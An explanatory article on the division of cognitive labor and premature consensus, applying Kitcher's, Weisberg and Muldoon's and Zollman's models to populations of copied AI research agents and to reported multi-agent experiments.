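# Division of Cognitive Labor and Premature Consensus in Populations of AI Researchers

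## What is being asked about many copies of one AI researcher

The division of cognitive labor is how a community's researchers are divided among rival approaches to a problem. Philosophers of science have studied it since about 1990, when Philip Kitcher modelled how scientists distribute themselves. A community can do badly even when every member reasons well, because good reasoners who see the same evidence tend to back the same approach. If that approach is wrong, nobody is left working on the alternative. Consensus is premature when a community agrees on an approach before the evidence could show that another is better.

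The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) retell a standard example, the history of peptic ulcer research, in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*. For decades, researchers disagreed about whether excess stomach acid or bacterial infection caused ulcers. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, and research on infection nearly stopped. A few dissenters carried on, and their line of work eventually produced decisive evidence that bacteria were the cause.

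AI companies now run research agents in large numbers, and these agents may form a community whose members are copies of one AI model. The copies share the same weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves) and differ only in instructions, context and random sampling. For example, a lab might give ten copies an open problem, such as why a certain training method makes models less honest, and a message board that all ten can read and write to. The lab doesn't list approaches, so each copy must decide what to try first, and all ten have learned from the same literature. After an hour, one copy posts an encouraging result, which the others can read at once. The question is whether the other nine should drop what they were doing.

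Similar setups have already been tried. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents with an identical prompt and a shared forum, looking for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also run a small population of "automated alignment researchers" on an open research problem.

### Why a group can afford a long shot

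A researcher with a decent method has to divide their time between improving it, which is fairly sure to help, and trying untested methods, which often yield little but occasionally lead to something much better.

The right choice depends on the size of the group, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the known method yields 5 units of progress a week. The untested one yields 8 if it is good and 2 if it is bad, and it has a one-in-four chance of being good, so it yields 3.5 a week on average. Two weeks remain. A lone researcher who tries the untested method in the first week loses 1.5 units on average that week. There is a one-in-four chance of gaining 3 extra units in the second week, an average gain of only 0.75, so the trial reduces expected progress.

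If ten researchers share their results and one of them makes the trial, the loss is still 1.5, but all ten can switch in the second week, so the expected gain is 0.25 × 3 × 10 = 7.5. The trial is well worth making if only one researcher makes it. If all ten do, the loss rises to 15 and the gain stays at 7.5.

So one copy should explore and nine should stay, but identical researchers have trouble dividing the work this way, and more intelligence would not fix that. Ten copies with the same information, the same instructions and no randomness will all make the same decision, so either all of them explore or none do. Choosing at random helps. If each copy explores with probability one in ten, the expected net gain is about 3.4 units, compared with 6 when exactly one explores, mostly because there is a 35% chance that no copy explores. The gain is the full 6 if one copy claims the job on the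 message board or a designer assigns it.

The example makes things too easy by letting a single week's trial settle the matter. Real results are noisy. A good approach can look bad the first time, and if everyone reads the discouraging result and gives up, no later trial will correct it. In a complete network, every researcher sees every other's results, so one unlucky result reaches the whole community. In a sparse network, each researcher sees the results of only a few others. In some models, groups with fewer communication links find the better theory more often, though more slowly. This is called the Zollman effect, after the philosopher Kevin Zollman. Fewer links help in those models by creating transient diversity, a variety of approaches that lasts long enough for the group to test them and then gives way to agreement. The eventual agreement matters as much as the variety, since a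 community that never agrees wastes most of its effort on approaches it has good reason to drop.

### How copies differ from colleagues

A human scientist's prior (what a researcher believes about an approach before seeing new evidence) comes from a particular education, a particular supervisor and a few failed projects. Copies share one training history, which should lower diversity. Anthropic calls its agents "low variance". When 30 agents built on the same model started making a game at the same time, 18 created a branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) with exactly the same name. In another swarm, where each agent was free to build anything impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which renders images by following rays of light, or a compiler that could compile its own source code. Although these agents could talk to each other throughout, those on similar projects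 still hit similar failures.

The branch-name case is weak evidence about research, because the choice is trivial and nobody gains much by picking an unusual name. Choosing a project is much closer to choosing a research approach. Anthropic reports no human comparison group for either case, and it expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because their contexts will differ and they won't all be Claude models.

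The ease of duplicating an AI researcher could, in principle, have the opposite effect. Assigning another person to a long shot requires a salary and may put a career at risk, whereas assigning another copy requires computing time. Singer and Garzino Demo argue that AI agents can easily explore in parallel alternatives that would delay human research by years, and that they avoid the interpersonal friction that sustained disagreement causes among people. If a model proposes an approach with probability *p* on each attempt, the probability that at least one of *n* independent copies proposes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an approach that the model proposes once in a thousand attempts, thirty copies give a 3% chance and a thousand copies give 63%. Duplication therefore increases the variety of approaches, but it cannot add any that the model never proposes, and it is inefficient because most of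 the additional copies repeat the approaches the model favours.

The effect of fast and complete sharing on diversity is harder to predict. Human researchers often learn of a rival's results months late and often never learn of the rival's failures, whereas copies can read everything on a shared board within seconds. This should lower diversity once the first results arrive, as Zollman's models describe. But agents can also use the board to say what they are working on, which lets others avoid crowded approaches. The agents in Anthropic's bug hunt learned to specialise in particular types of flaw, but the agents that built ray tracers crowded together even though they also had a channel for communicating.

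Copies that can share everything they know may still not do so. Anthropic also had groups of four agents choose between two options, giving each agent some decisive facts that the others lacked. For most of the models tested, the groups picked the better option far less often than a single agent that had all the facts.

Copies have no careers and, by default, no credit of their own. In human science, as Singer and Garzino Demo point out, a contrarian who turns out to be right earns outsized credit, which makes an unpopular approach worth the risk. People also defend theories because they have put ten years and their reputation into them, which is a rather bad reason. Both motives keep minority approaches alive. A copy has neither, and can abandon its approach at the first contrary result without embarrassment. But a copy also doesn't face the pressure to publish before a contract runs out,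 which pushes many young scientists toward safe topics. The net effect is probably less diversity, unless designers build in a substitute for credit. Singer and Garzino Demo propose that designers reward agents for divergence, but they don't test the scheme.

The last difference is the one that a designer controls most directly. No research director can tell a chemist to believe sincerely, from Monday, in a theory that the chemist finds silly. With a copy, an instruction to assume the theory and work out its consequences is routine, and it should raise the diversity of approaches. Singer and Garzino Demo list three ways to vary AI agents:

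- random sampling, where a setting called temperature makes unlikely continuations more common;
- perspective, where one prompt asks for the reasoning of a neoclassical economist and another for that of a political theorist;
- constitution, meaning a different underlying model with different training data or a different architecture.

Copies, by definition, can have only the first two.

### Beliefs, approaches and errors

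Singer and Garzino Demo make two claims that seem to conflict. The first is that differently prompted agents can gain the benefits of varied perspectives without a second model. The second is that prompting one model to play devil's advocate is not good enough, because the critic has the same training as the author and will generally share its gaps. If the training data lack a certain chemical interaction, the critic will miss it too. Both claims can be true, because "diversity" refers to three different things that discussions often fail to distinguish.

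A research community can be diverse in its members' starting beliefs, or priors, and in the approaches they actually work on, and it can easily have one kind of diversity without the other. Ten scientists may privately favour ten theories but all work on the one that attracts funding, while ten copies with the same prior may work on ten theories because somebody told them to. Keeping a neglected approach alive depends on what researchers work on, and their beliefs matter mainly because they affect what researchers do next. An agent assigned an approach it doesn't believe in may give up after a mild setback, or write up an ambiguous result as a failure.

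Diversity of errors is the degree to which researchers make different mistakes, so that one catches what another misses. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain kind of flaw 20% of the time. Three reviewers whose mistakes are independent will all miss it in 0.2³, or 0.8%, of cases. Three reviewers who always fail together will miss it in 20% of cases, as often as one alone. Copies presumably fall somewhere in between. A wide range of approaches does not prevent shared errors, since ten agents can test ten different drugs and all misread the data because of the same faulty statistical habit. A monoculture is a community whose members use the same methods or tools and so tend to share the same blind spots. A population of copies may be a monoculture even if its projects are varied.

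Instructions should work well for varying the copies' approaches, less reliably for varying their beliefs, and least for varying their errors. This ordering is a conjecture based on how the systems work, and measurements could show it to be wrong.

### Problems with a verifier and problems without

These concerns matter less for problems that have a good verifier, which is a test or score that reliably shows whether one result is better than another. Proof checkers are among the best verifiers. With a good verifier, only one agent in the population needs to succeed, because the others can confirm its result and a mistaken majority can't overrule it. Shared errors of judgment also do less harm, because the agents rely less on judgment.

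Without a verifier, the population has to rely on opinion both to choose what to pursue and to recognise whether it worked. Copies that share a blind spot can fail at both. Much of what people mean by research direction consists of judgments that have no verifier, such as which question is worth asking, whether an explanation is right, and whether a surprising measurement is a discovery or a bug.

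Anthropic's experiments include one task near each end of the range from checkable to open-ended. Software flaws are fairly checkable, and the 45 agents in the bug hunt kept finding new ones at a roughly constant rate, although the final judge of each finding was another AI agent, which is not an ideal verifier. In the open-ended task, swarms spent twelve hours building a fantasy game, and the games were bad under every prompt Anthropic tried, including one with prescribed roles and one with an agent as chief executive. The verifier may not explain the whole contrast, because the bug hunters hardly depended on each other's work, while the game builders had to merge theirs into one program. Anthropic attributes much of the trouble to this need to combine work and to the models' poor taste in games.

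A verifier doesn't remove the need for variety either. Landscape models treat each research approach as a point whose height represents its value, and researchers search for high points. A local optimum is an approach that no small change improves, although a very different approach is better. Even with a perfectly reliable score, a whole population will climb the nearest hill and stay there, because every small step away from the top really is worse.

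### The present scale

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published measurements of its own AI research and development. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the figure as over 30,000. By Anthropic's count, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used a scale from the research institute Epoch AI, on which "leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic rated none of the work it measured as fully autonomous.

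The thirty thousand agents do a mix of research and engineering, so they aren't equivalent to thirty thousand scientists working on one problem. The count also doesn't show how many agents study the same question or read each other's findings, which would matter most here. Outside scrutiny also suggests that agents shouldn't be equated with scientists. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the evaluation nonprofit METR, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research, found that people remain in control and that much of the acceleration comes from their use of AI as a research assistant. METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon." METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR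 found most informative, so readers can check only part of this.

Some in the field explicitly aim to put larger populations of AI researchers on single problems. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, looks forward to thousands of AI scientists working together on one problem, and warns in the same passage that such systems could "automate error." For now, the people who direct the agents presumably supply much of the variety, because they have different hunches and assign different tasks. As agents choose more of what to try, that source of variety shrinks, and the copies will need another.

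## Models of how scientists spread themselves over rival approaches

Most scientists choose which theories to work on, and a field with two live theories usually has people working on both. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher 1990) asks whether perfectly reasonable scientists would divide themselves this way. Its first example is an invented story about phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off, until Antoine Lavoisier's chemistry displaced the theory. Suppose that just before noon on April 23, 1787, the evidence favours phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49, and that an experiment of Lavoisier's at noon reverses the two figures. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, they all work on phlogiston that morning and all switch to Lavoisier's theory once the news has spread. No chemist has made a mistake, but Kitcher considers the community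 badly run because everyone is always working on a theory that is barely ahead.

A chemist can believe the better theory and still work on the other, but Kitcher thinks this choice would still need explaining. A chemist who wants only true beliefs has no reason to spend years on a theory that is probably false. The chemist has a reason only when they take into account that plenty of colleagues are already working on the better one.

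### The value of the twelfth researcher

Kitcher turns this into a calculation about a community of *N* researchers who can use either of two methods to find the structure of a molecule. The chance that a method delivers the answer rises with the number of people using it. In the simpler of his two versions, that chance is *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *n* is the number of people on the method, *p* is the chance the method would have with unlimited labour, and *k* measures how quickly the chance rises with effort. The first person adds the most, and each later one adds less. Kitcher also assumes that anyone can recognise a correct answer, so the problem has a verifier. He assumes that the two methods can't both work, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two chances.

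In an example with invented numbers, twelve researchers are divided between two approaches, A and B. If *n* people work on A, it succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − e^(−0.3*n*)). If *m* people work on B, it succeeds with probability 0.4(1 − e^(−0.3*m*)).

| How the twelve choose | On A | On B | Group's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone joins the likelier approach | 12 | 0 | 0.584 |
| Somebody arranges the best split | 7 | 5 | 0.837 |
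| Each seeks the best chance of a prize | 8 | 4 | 0.825 |
| Each picks A with probability 7/12 | 7 on average | 5 on average | 0.815 on average |

Researchers who only want to be right all join A. The twelfth raises the group's chance of success by about 0.006, but would raise it by 0.104 by working alone on B. Kitcher's formula for the best number of researchers on A is (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂)/2*k*, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances that A and B succeed with unlimited labour. Here it gives 6.7. Dividing the group makes sense when there are many researchers, when the methods respond quickly to effort, or when the two methods have fairly similar chances of success. These conditions are not very demanding. With these numbers, a group of twelve should ignore B only if *p*₁ is at least about 27 times *p*₂.

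Telling researchers where everyone else is working doesn't spread them out if each wants only to be on the approach that succeeds. Suppose six researchers are on A and five are on B. A twelfth will join A, because A would then have a 0.527 chance of succeeding, while B would have a 0.334 chance if she joined it instead. The researchers on B can make the same comparison and will switch to A. So a message board that showed ten copies of an AI researcher what the others were doing would not, by itself, spread them out.

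Kitcher then imagines scientists who care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone who used it has an equal chance of the prize, so a researcher's chance of winning is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people on it. When all twelve are on A, each has a 4.9% chance. The first to switch to B would have a 10.4% chance, so people start to switch. They stop when eight are on A, with a 6.8% chance each, and four are on B, with 7.0% each, because anyone who switched then would drop to 6.2%. The group's chance of success is then 0.825, not far below the best possible, although nobody was trying to help the group. Kitcher concludes that the thirst for fame and fortune, usually seen as corrupting science, can benefit it. He developed the argument further in his 1993 book, *The Advancement of Science*.

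Ambition works less well when an approach needs a critical mass. In Kitcher's second version of the model, the first few people on a method achieve almost nothing, progress then speeds up, and it levels off once the method has all the people it can use. Suppose sixty researchers choose between two such methods, A and B, which again have chances of 0.6 and 0.4 and can each use twenty people. An even split would make success certain. But if all sixty start on A, each has a 1% chance of the prize, and a person who left alone for B would have a 0.3% chance, so nobody leaves. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. If ten people move to B together, each has a 2% chance.

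By custom, though, scientific credit goes to whoever makes a discovery first, not to someone drawn at random from everyone who used the right method. This is called the priority rule, and it can seem unfair to a runner-up who was a week behind. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defends it as a way to divide resources among research programs to society's benefit. He compares it with a scheme he calls Marge, which rewards scientists according to how much they add to their own project's chance of success. As Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) explain the comparison in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, the priority rule draws more people to the project with the better prospects, and so comes closer to the ideal division. This makes sense when both projects might succeed, because a second success is worth little and the weaker project is more likely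 to come second.

*Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) reports that Strevens later qualified his account, observing that real scientists crowd onto mainstream projects more than they should. He attributes this to the fact that many projects have no objective measure of success for years. In the meantime, scientists depend on the opinion of their peers, who may underrate unpopular work and cut off its funding before it has had time to succeed. Competition for credit therefore spreads scientists out only if the community will recognise a success from an unpopular approach, which is much more likely when the problem has a verifier.

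### Assigning copies instead of making them compete

By default, copies receive no individual credit, so they would behave like the researchers who want only to be right. They also share an estimate of which approach is more likely to succeed, so all twelve would join A.

In the example, the copies can avoid all joining A in several ways, most of which don't involve competition. If somebody assigns seven copies to A and five to B, the group gets 0.837, the result of the best split. If nobody can coordinate them, each copy can draw a random number and join A with probability 7/12. The group then averages 0.815, because the draws sometimes produce a lopsided split. That is only 0.022 below the best split and 0.231 above the result when everyone joins A. Even if each copy flipped a fair coin, the group would average 0.811.

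Copies could also work out the assignment themselves if they chose one at a time, each picking the approach where it would add more to the group's chance of success. The first two would choose A, the third would choose B, and the twelve would end up split seven and five between A and B. If all twelve applied this rule at once, before any had chosen, they would all choose A.

A designer could instead make the copies compete for a simulated prize, which in this example would do slightly better than random choice and slightly worse than assignment. But competing to be first gives researchers reasons to hide what they know, and Kitcher's list of vices that might serve the community includes greed and fraud. He relied on ambition because he was asking how scientists could divide their labour when nobody could give them orders. A company that runs copies can assign them to approaches directly,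 so it doesn't need to make them compete.

This use of the model fits its history. Kitcher's approach descends from 1879 work by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, and Viola, citing Strevens, notes that Peirce was advising a superintendent who had to divide resources among projects.

### What a planner would have to know

Kitcher imagines a philosopher-monarch who never misjudges a theory and can put any scientist to work on anything. A laboratory that directs copies of an AI researcher has nearly as much control over them, but it can easily misjudge theories.

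Muldoon and Weisberg object that Kitcher's and Strevens's models assume scientists know too much. To calculate their chance of a reward, scientists in these models must know how many people are working on each project and how adding people changes its chance of success. Real scientists rarely know either. Muldoon and Weisberg built a simulation in which they could remove this knowledge to see how much it matters.

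One simulation placed 500 researchers at random on a 35-by-35 surface, where distance stands for difficulty of communication, and let each one see only the colleagues within a certain radius. Two projects had the same maximum chance of success, but one needed more people to reach it. Each researcher joined the project they thought they would add more to. With a radius of about 24, everyone could see everyone, and the simulation reproduced the earlier results. At a radius of 12 or less, most researchers chose the easier project, which is a severe misallocation in a group that large. Below 7, nobody worked on the harder one. This happened because hundreds of researchers each saw only a few colleagues and so thought the easier project was short of people.

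Muldoon and Weisberg also let the researchers disagree about how easy the projects were. They set the two projects' true easiness parameters at 0.02 and 0.03 and drew each researcher's beliefs at random around those values. When the typical error was 0.005, 1% of the researchers ended up on the wrong project. When it was 0.02, as large as one of the true values, 7% did. The figure rose to nearly 12% when one project was much easier than the other. These errors are modest and do far less damage than not knowing where other people are working.

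A laboratory that directs copies mostly avoids the more damaging problem, because it knows which copies it has assigned to which approach. The copies can know this too if they have a shared record. But the record may be wrong if a copy drifts away from its assignment, and it covers only that company's copies. Nobody directs the research of all AI companies, so two laboratories with similar models could easily divide their copies in the same way and neglect the same approach.

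The other problem applies to the laboratory too. Muldoon and Weisberg argue that a project's "chance of success" can't be a fact about the project. They reason that phlogiston chemistry was never going to explain combustion, so its true chance was zero, and a chance between zero and one can only express what the community is willing to bet. Kitcher anticipated a milder form of this worry and replied that exact probabilities are an idealization of something scientists really have, such as a sense that too many people are using a method.

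Copies of an AI model all favour the same approach. The random errors in Muldoon and Weisberg's simulation were centred on the truth and partly cancelled out, but an error that comes from shared training would not cancel. Viola cites the philosopher Alvin Goldman's point that scientists who disagree about which method is best will spread out even if they all care only about the truth, but copies lose most of that protection because they tend to agree.

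But a planner can replace it without knowing much, as the example of twelve researchers shows. An even split of six and six gives the group a 0.835 chance of success whatever the chances of A and B, provided they sum to one. Putting everyone on A does better only if A's chance is above about 86%. Suppose the copies are badly wrong, and A's real chance is 0.2 and B's is 0.8. The split of seven and five, which they chose using their mistaken estimate, still has a 0.797 chance of success, compared with 0.195 for putting everyone on A. Dividing the group therefore protects well against a shared misjudgment, and the planner doesn't have to know which approach the copies have overrated.

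The insurance has gaps because it assumes that both approaches respond equally well to effort. It also fails if the planner is confidently wrong, because a planner who gives B less than about a 3.5% chance would assign nobody to it. A planner that is a copy of the same model as the researchers probably shares their confidence. Assigning a fixed minimum number of copies to each serious approach would help here because the minimum doesn't depend on anyone's estimate.

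Human science has some experience of partial central direction, and not all of it is encouraging. Viola discusses the Human Brain Project, a European Commission flagship that set out to simulate the brain by computer, starting from single neurons. In 2014, almost eight hundred scientists signed an open letter protesting the project, and many neuroscientists considered the promise of a realistic simulation very premature. Whether or not the critics were right, a funder that can spread researchers across rival approaches can also concentrate them on one.

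Viola's other complaint about Kitcher is that his scientists change methods without spending any time or effort. A chemist who switched from X-ray crystallography to building models would need weeks to prepare a laboratory and read the literature, and some changes of method take months of training. Viola concludes that a community which wants variety should create it early, by training and hiring different kinds of people. Copies of an AI can switch methods with very little time or effort, which makes reassignment practical, but they have all had the same training, so a laboratory must create variety after training.

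The biggest gap in Kitcher's model may be that it takes the approaches, A and B, as given. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) objects that new theories have to come from the same labour that develops the existing ones, so a community that assigns everybody to an existing theory will never have another. It instead simulates a community in which a theory becomes more attractive as more people currently work on it, because they can specialise, and less attractive as past contributions use up the interesting questions. Starting a new theory always has the same modest value. The community goes through cycles in which people gather around a theory, exhaust it and move on. A laboratory's plan to put seven copies on A and five on B is therefore incomplete, because the answer may be C and somebody has to be free to think of it.

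### Mavericks and followers

*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon 2009) replaces the list of approaches with a landscape, a grid of 101 by 101 squares whose opposite edges join. Each square is an approach, meaning a particular combination of research question, instruments, methods of analysis and background theory. The height of a square represents the importance of what a researcher would learn there. The landscape has two smooth hills, and the rest is flat and worthless. Researchers start on the flat ground and can't see the whole landscape, so *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg 2010) describes their work as more like foraging than economic optimization.

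The simulation has three kinds of researcher:

- Controls ignore everyone else, keep going while their results improve, and turn in a random direction when results get worse.
- Followers look at the eight neighbouring squares and move to one that somebody has already visited, if it is better than their own.
- Mavericks move to neighbouring squares that nobody has visited, and turn back if results get worse.

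In groups of ten, the controls found both summits in 95 of 100 runs, but half of those 95 runs took more than 2,500 rounds. The mavericks found both summits in 99% of runs, in an average of 80 rounds. The followers never found both, and found one in only 3% of runs. Even groups of two hundred followers found both summits only 12% of the time.

Weisberg and Muldoon then mixed followers and mavericks. Four hundred followers on their own visited 17% of the squares on the hills, and adding ten mavericks raised this to 28%. (The paper calls this a 165% increase, but 0.28 is 65% more than 0.17.) They concluded that mavericks make discoveries of their own and also free stuck followers and lead them to better ground. Since being a maverick presumably takes more resources, because mavericks can't borrow a neighbour's techniques and equipment, they suggested that the best community would have many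 followers and a few mavericks.

The evidence for this picture is weaker than it looks, although builders of AI research populations have since borrowed the maverick role. According to the same paper, ten mavericks with no followers visit 12% of the hill squares in the same number of rounds, so the 11 percentage points they added to the group of four hundred could be almost entirely their own work. Another of Weisberg and Muldoon's experiments provides better support. They kept the population at 400 and replaced between 2% and 10% of the followers with mavericks, and the number of squares visited tripled and then quadrupled. But that count includes worthless flat squares, and mavericks visit many of those themselves.

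The followers' reported behaviour also doesn't seem to match their published rule. Under that rule, a follower moves to a visited square only if that square is better than its current one, and otherwise looks for an unvisited neighbour. On flat ground no square is better than any other, so a follower that obeyed the rule would keep stepping onto new ground. Yet Weisberg and Muldoon report that most followers who started far from the hills never got near them, because they circled on their own trails or on each other's.

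Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, identified errors that had led to Weisberg and Muldoon's conclusions. They argued that Weisberg and Muldoon had shown no epistemic reason for dividing labour between the two types, and that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best way to search. They also tried more rugged landscapes, known as NK landscapes, and were sceptical that learning from others helps when a problem is complex.

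Johanna Thoma's *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited* (2015) criticizes the design of Weisberg and Muldoon's model. In their simulation, groups made up only of mavericks outperformed the others, so the argument for keeping followers depended on the assumption that mavericks cost more. Thoma attributed this result to implausible restrictions on the simulated researchers, who know only about neighbouring squares and move one step at a time. Real scientists can read about distant work and take up something quite different. In her model, explorers look for approaches unlike those of other people, and extractors work close to what others have found without repeating it. Mixed groups then do better than uniform ones, as long as the researchers are not too inflexible in choosing new approaches or too ignorant of work unlike their own.

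Thoma's result seems the most relevant to copies, because they should satisfy her two conditions better than people do. Copies can change approach easily and can read everything on a shared board. Her model gives a laboratory some reason to assign both roles, although the right proportions would depend on the problem. The older argument about the cost of mavericks is weaker for copies.

Weisberg and Muldoon's original numbers, however, are not a sound basis for any design. Besides the errors, the main measure of success was the share of valuable squares visited, which favours any rule that avoids revisiting squares. The model also leaves out misleading results, because a single visit to a square always reveals its true value.

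### The penalty for parallel research

Economists describe more simply what happens when a community adds researchers. In Charles Jones's widely used 1995 growth model, the flow of new ideas is proportional to *L*^λ, where *L* is the number of researchers and λ is usually below one. An exponent below one represents the loss from working in parallel, since two researchers may make the same discovery and the second discovery adds nothing. If λ is 0.5, a company that goes from 100 copies of an AI researcher to 10,000 pays for a hundred times as many copies but increases its research output only tenfold.

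The formula treats λ as a fixed number, but Kitcher's model shows why the penalty should depend on how researchers divide their work. If the group in the earlier example grows from twelve researchers to twenty-four and all of them work on A, its chance of success rises only from 0.584 to 0.600. With the best split at each size, it rises from 0.837 to 0.973. An exponent that economists estimated from human research would therefore reflect how human researchers, with their different training, opinions and ambitions, divide their work. Copies choosing for themselves would probably overlap more and have a lower exponent, and a laboratory could raise the exponent by assigning them to different approaches.

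## Network models of settling too early on a wrong theory

A real experiment can mislead, unlike a visit to a square in a landscape model. Network models allow for misleading results, and the Zollman effect was found in them: groups with fewer communication links find the better theory more often. If the effect holds for copies, it is a reason not to give them a board they can all read.

### A gambling problem with colleagues

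The models start from the bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses between two slot machines that pay out at different rates and can learn a machine's rate only by playing it. Playing the machine that looks worse costs money, but a gambler who never plays it may never discover that it pays more. Scientists choosing between two methods are in much the same position, since they learn how well a method works mainly by using it.

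In 1998 the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal gave the gambler colleagues. Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), applied their model to science. He imagines medical researchers who have an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each round has three steps:

1. Each researcher picks the treatment that currently looks better to them and tries it a fixed number of times.
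2. Each researcher sees their own results and those of their neighbours in the network.
3. Each researcher revises their belief about the new treatment by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence.

Researchers learn nothing about the new treatment by using the old one, so if they all go back to the old treatment, they get no more evidence about the new one and never return to it. Overestimating the new treatment is less dangerous, because researchers who favor it keep producing evidence that can correct their mistake. When the old treatment is better, every network in the model ends up using it.

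Zollman gives an example with four researchers, who put the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Only the last two try it. The new treatment is better, but each of them gets a mildly unfavourable result, which a better treatment produces 40% of the time and a worse one 60% of the time. The chance that both get such a result is 16%. Once everyone has heard both results, even the most optimistic researcher puts the chance that the treatment is better at 46%, and nobody tries it again. Had she seen only her own result, she would have put it at about 56% and kept trying the treatment.

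Bala and Goyal proved something similar for infinitely many people in a line, each of whom sees only the person on either side. Under mild assumptions about their initial beliefs, they are guaranteed to find the better option. If the line also has a "royal family", a few members whom everybody watches, they are no longer guaranteed to find it, because a run of bad luck in the royal family can mislead everyone at once.

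Real laboratories are finite, and a royal family both adds links and makes some people more influential than others. Zollman separated these two effects by simulating three kinds of small network. In a ring, each researcher sees two neighbours. A wheel is a ring with one member whom everyone can see. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone. He made the new treatment the better one, drew the initial beliefs at random and ran each network 10,000 times. The ring was the most reliable at every size he tried, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. All members of a complete network are equally influential, so its low reliability suggests that the harm comes from the number of links.

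Ten researchers find the better treatment in about 89% of runs when connected in a complete network and in about 97% when connected in a ring. These figures are for a new treatment that works 50.1% of the time and an old one that works 50% of the time, with each researcher running 1,000 trials per round. The ring is more reliable but slower, because evidence for the better treatment also spreads slowly around it.

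Zollman then tested every possible network of three to six researchers. The best predictor of success was density, the share of possible links that exist, and sparser networks succeeded more often. Networks of six succeeded in roughly 80% to 90% of runs, but their average time to success varied much more, from a few hundred rounds to over a thousand. Of the five most reliable networks, most had so few links that removing any one would have split the network in two. The five fastest had all or nearly all possible links.

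He also looked at how the complete network of six abandoned the better treatment. After disappointing results, about four times as many of its members changed treatment as in the most reliable network. When only one researcher was still using the new treatment, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have no one using it a round later. Its members had heard so much of the same evidence that their beliefs were close to even, and one more bad result was enough to make them switch.

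### One unlucky result among four researchers

In a 2010 version, Zollman let researchers be unsure about both methods and represented their beliefs with Beta distributions. A Beta distribution has two parameters, α and β, which work like counts of imaginary past successes and failures. A researcher with a Beta(3,2) prior expects a method to succeed 3/5 of the time. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the estimate becomes (α + *s*)/(α + β + *n*). Large parameters make a researcher stubborn, because new results are a small part of the total.

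In the following example, four researchers choose between an old method, which everyone knows succeeds half the time, and a new one. The new method succeeds 55% of the time, but nobody knows this. Researchers 1 and 2 expect it to beat the old method, so they try it ten times each. Researchers 3 and 4 stay with the old one. The researchers form a ring in the order 1–3–2–4, and each sees only their neighbors' results. Researchers 3 and 4 therefore see the results of both 1 and 2, who can't see each other's.

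| Researcher | Prior for the new method | Estimate before | Successes in 10 | Estimate after, full sharing | Estimate after, ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(3,2) | 0.60 | 6 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 2 | Beta(4,3) | 0.57 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 3 | Beta(2,3) | 0.40 | none tried | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Beta(2,3) | 0.40 | none tried | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With full sharing, researchers 1 and 2 both count 8 successes in 20 trials. Their estimates fall to 0.44, they return to the old method, and no one tries the new one again. In the ring, researcher 1 knows only about their own 6 successes and keeps using the new method. If researcher 1 keeps getting 6 out of 10, researchers 3 and 4 will reach an estimate of 0.51 after three more rounds and try the new method themselves. Researcher 2 can see their results and may then return to it.

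These particular results are unlucky, but the ring also has the advantage on average. With full sharing, the new method dies out in the first round if it succeeds in 9 or fewer of the 20 trials, a probability of about 25%. In the ring, it dies out only if researchers 1 and 2 both get 4 or fewer successes, a probability of about 7%. The ring makes it less likely that bad luck will stop both researchers at the same time, but it doesn't protect individuals from being misled, since there is a 45% chance that at least one of them gives up.

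The advantage depends on where the testers are in the ring. If researchers 1 and 2 were neighbours, each would see the other's results, and both would give up in 25% of cases, as with full sharing. But the new method would die out in only about 19% of cases, because sometimes a sceptic who had seen only the luckier tester's results would take it up. A sparse network therefore protects a new method best when its testers don't all see the same bad results.

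### What stubborn researchers change

Stubborn researchers can keep a method in use without hiding any results. Suppose every prior parameter in the example is ten times as large, giving researcher 1 a Beta(30,20) prior and researcher 2 a Beta(40,30) prior. Their initial estimates are the same as before, but after seeing 8 successes in 20 trials they still estimate the new method's success rate at 0.54 and 0.53, so both continue using it. But sceptics are also harder to persuade. If the new method succeeded in exactly 55% of trials, a researcher with a Beta(2,3) prior would need to see just over 10 trials before switching to it, while one with a Beta(20,30) prior would need just over 100.

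In his 2010 simulations, Zollman normally drew the parameters of each researcher's prior at random between 0 and 4, so a single round of 1,000 trials would far outweigh any prior. He then raised the maximum in networks of seven researchers. At a maximum of around 3,000, the average prior had as much weight as three rounds of a researcher's own work, and the ring, wheel and complete networks were about equally reliable. With much stronger priors, the ranking reversed, and the complete network was by far the most reliable.

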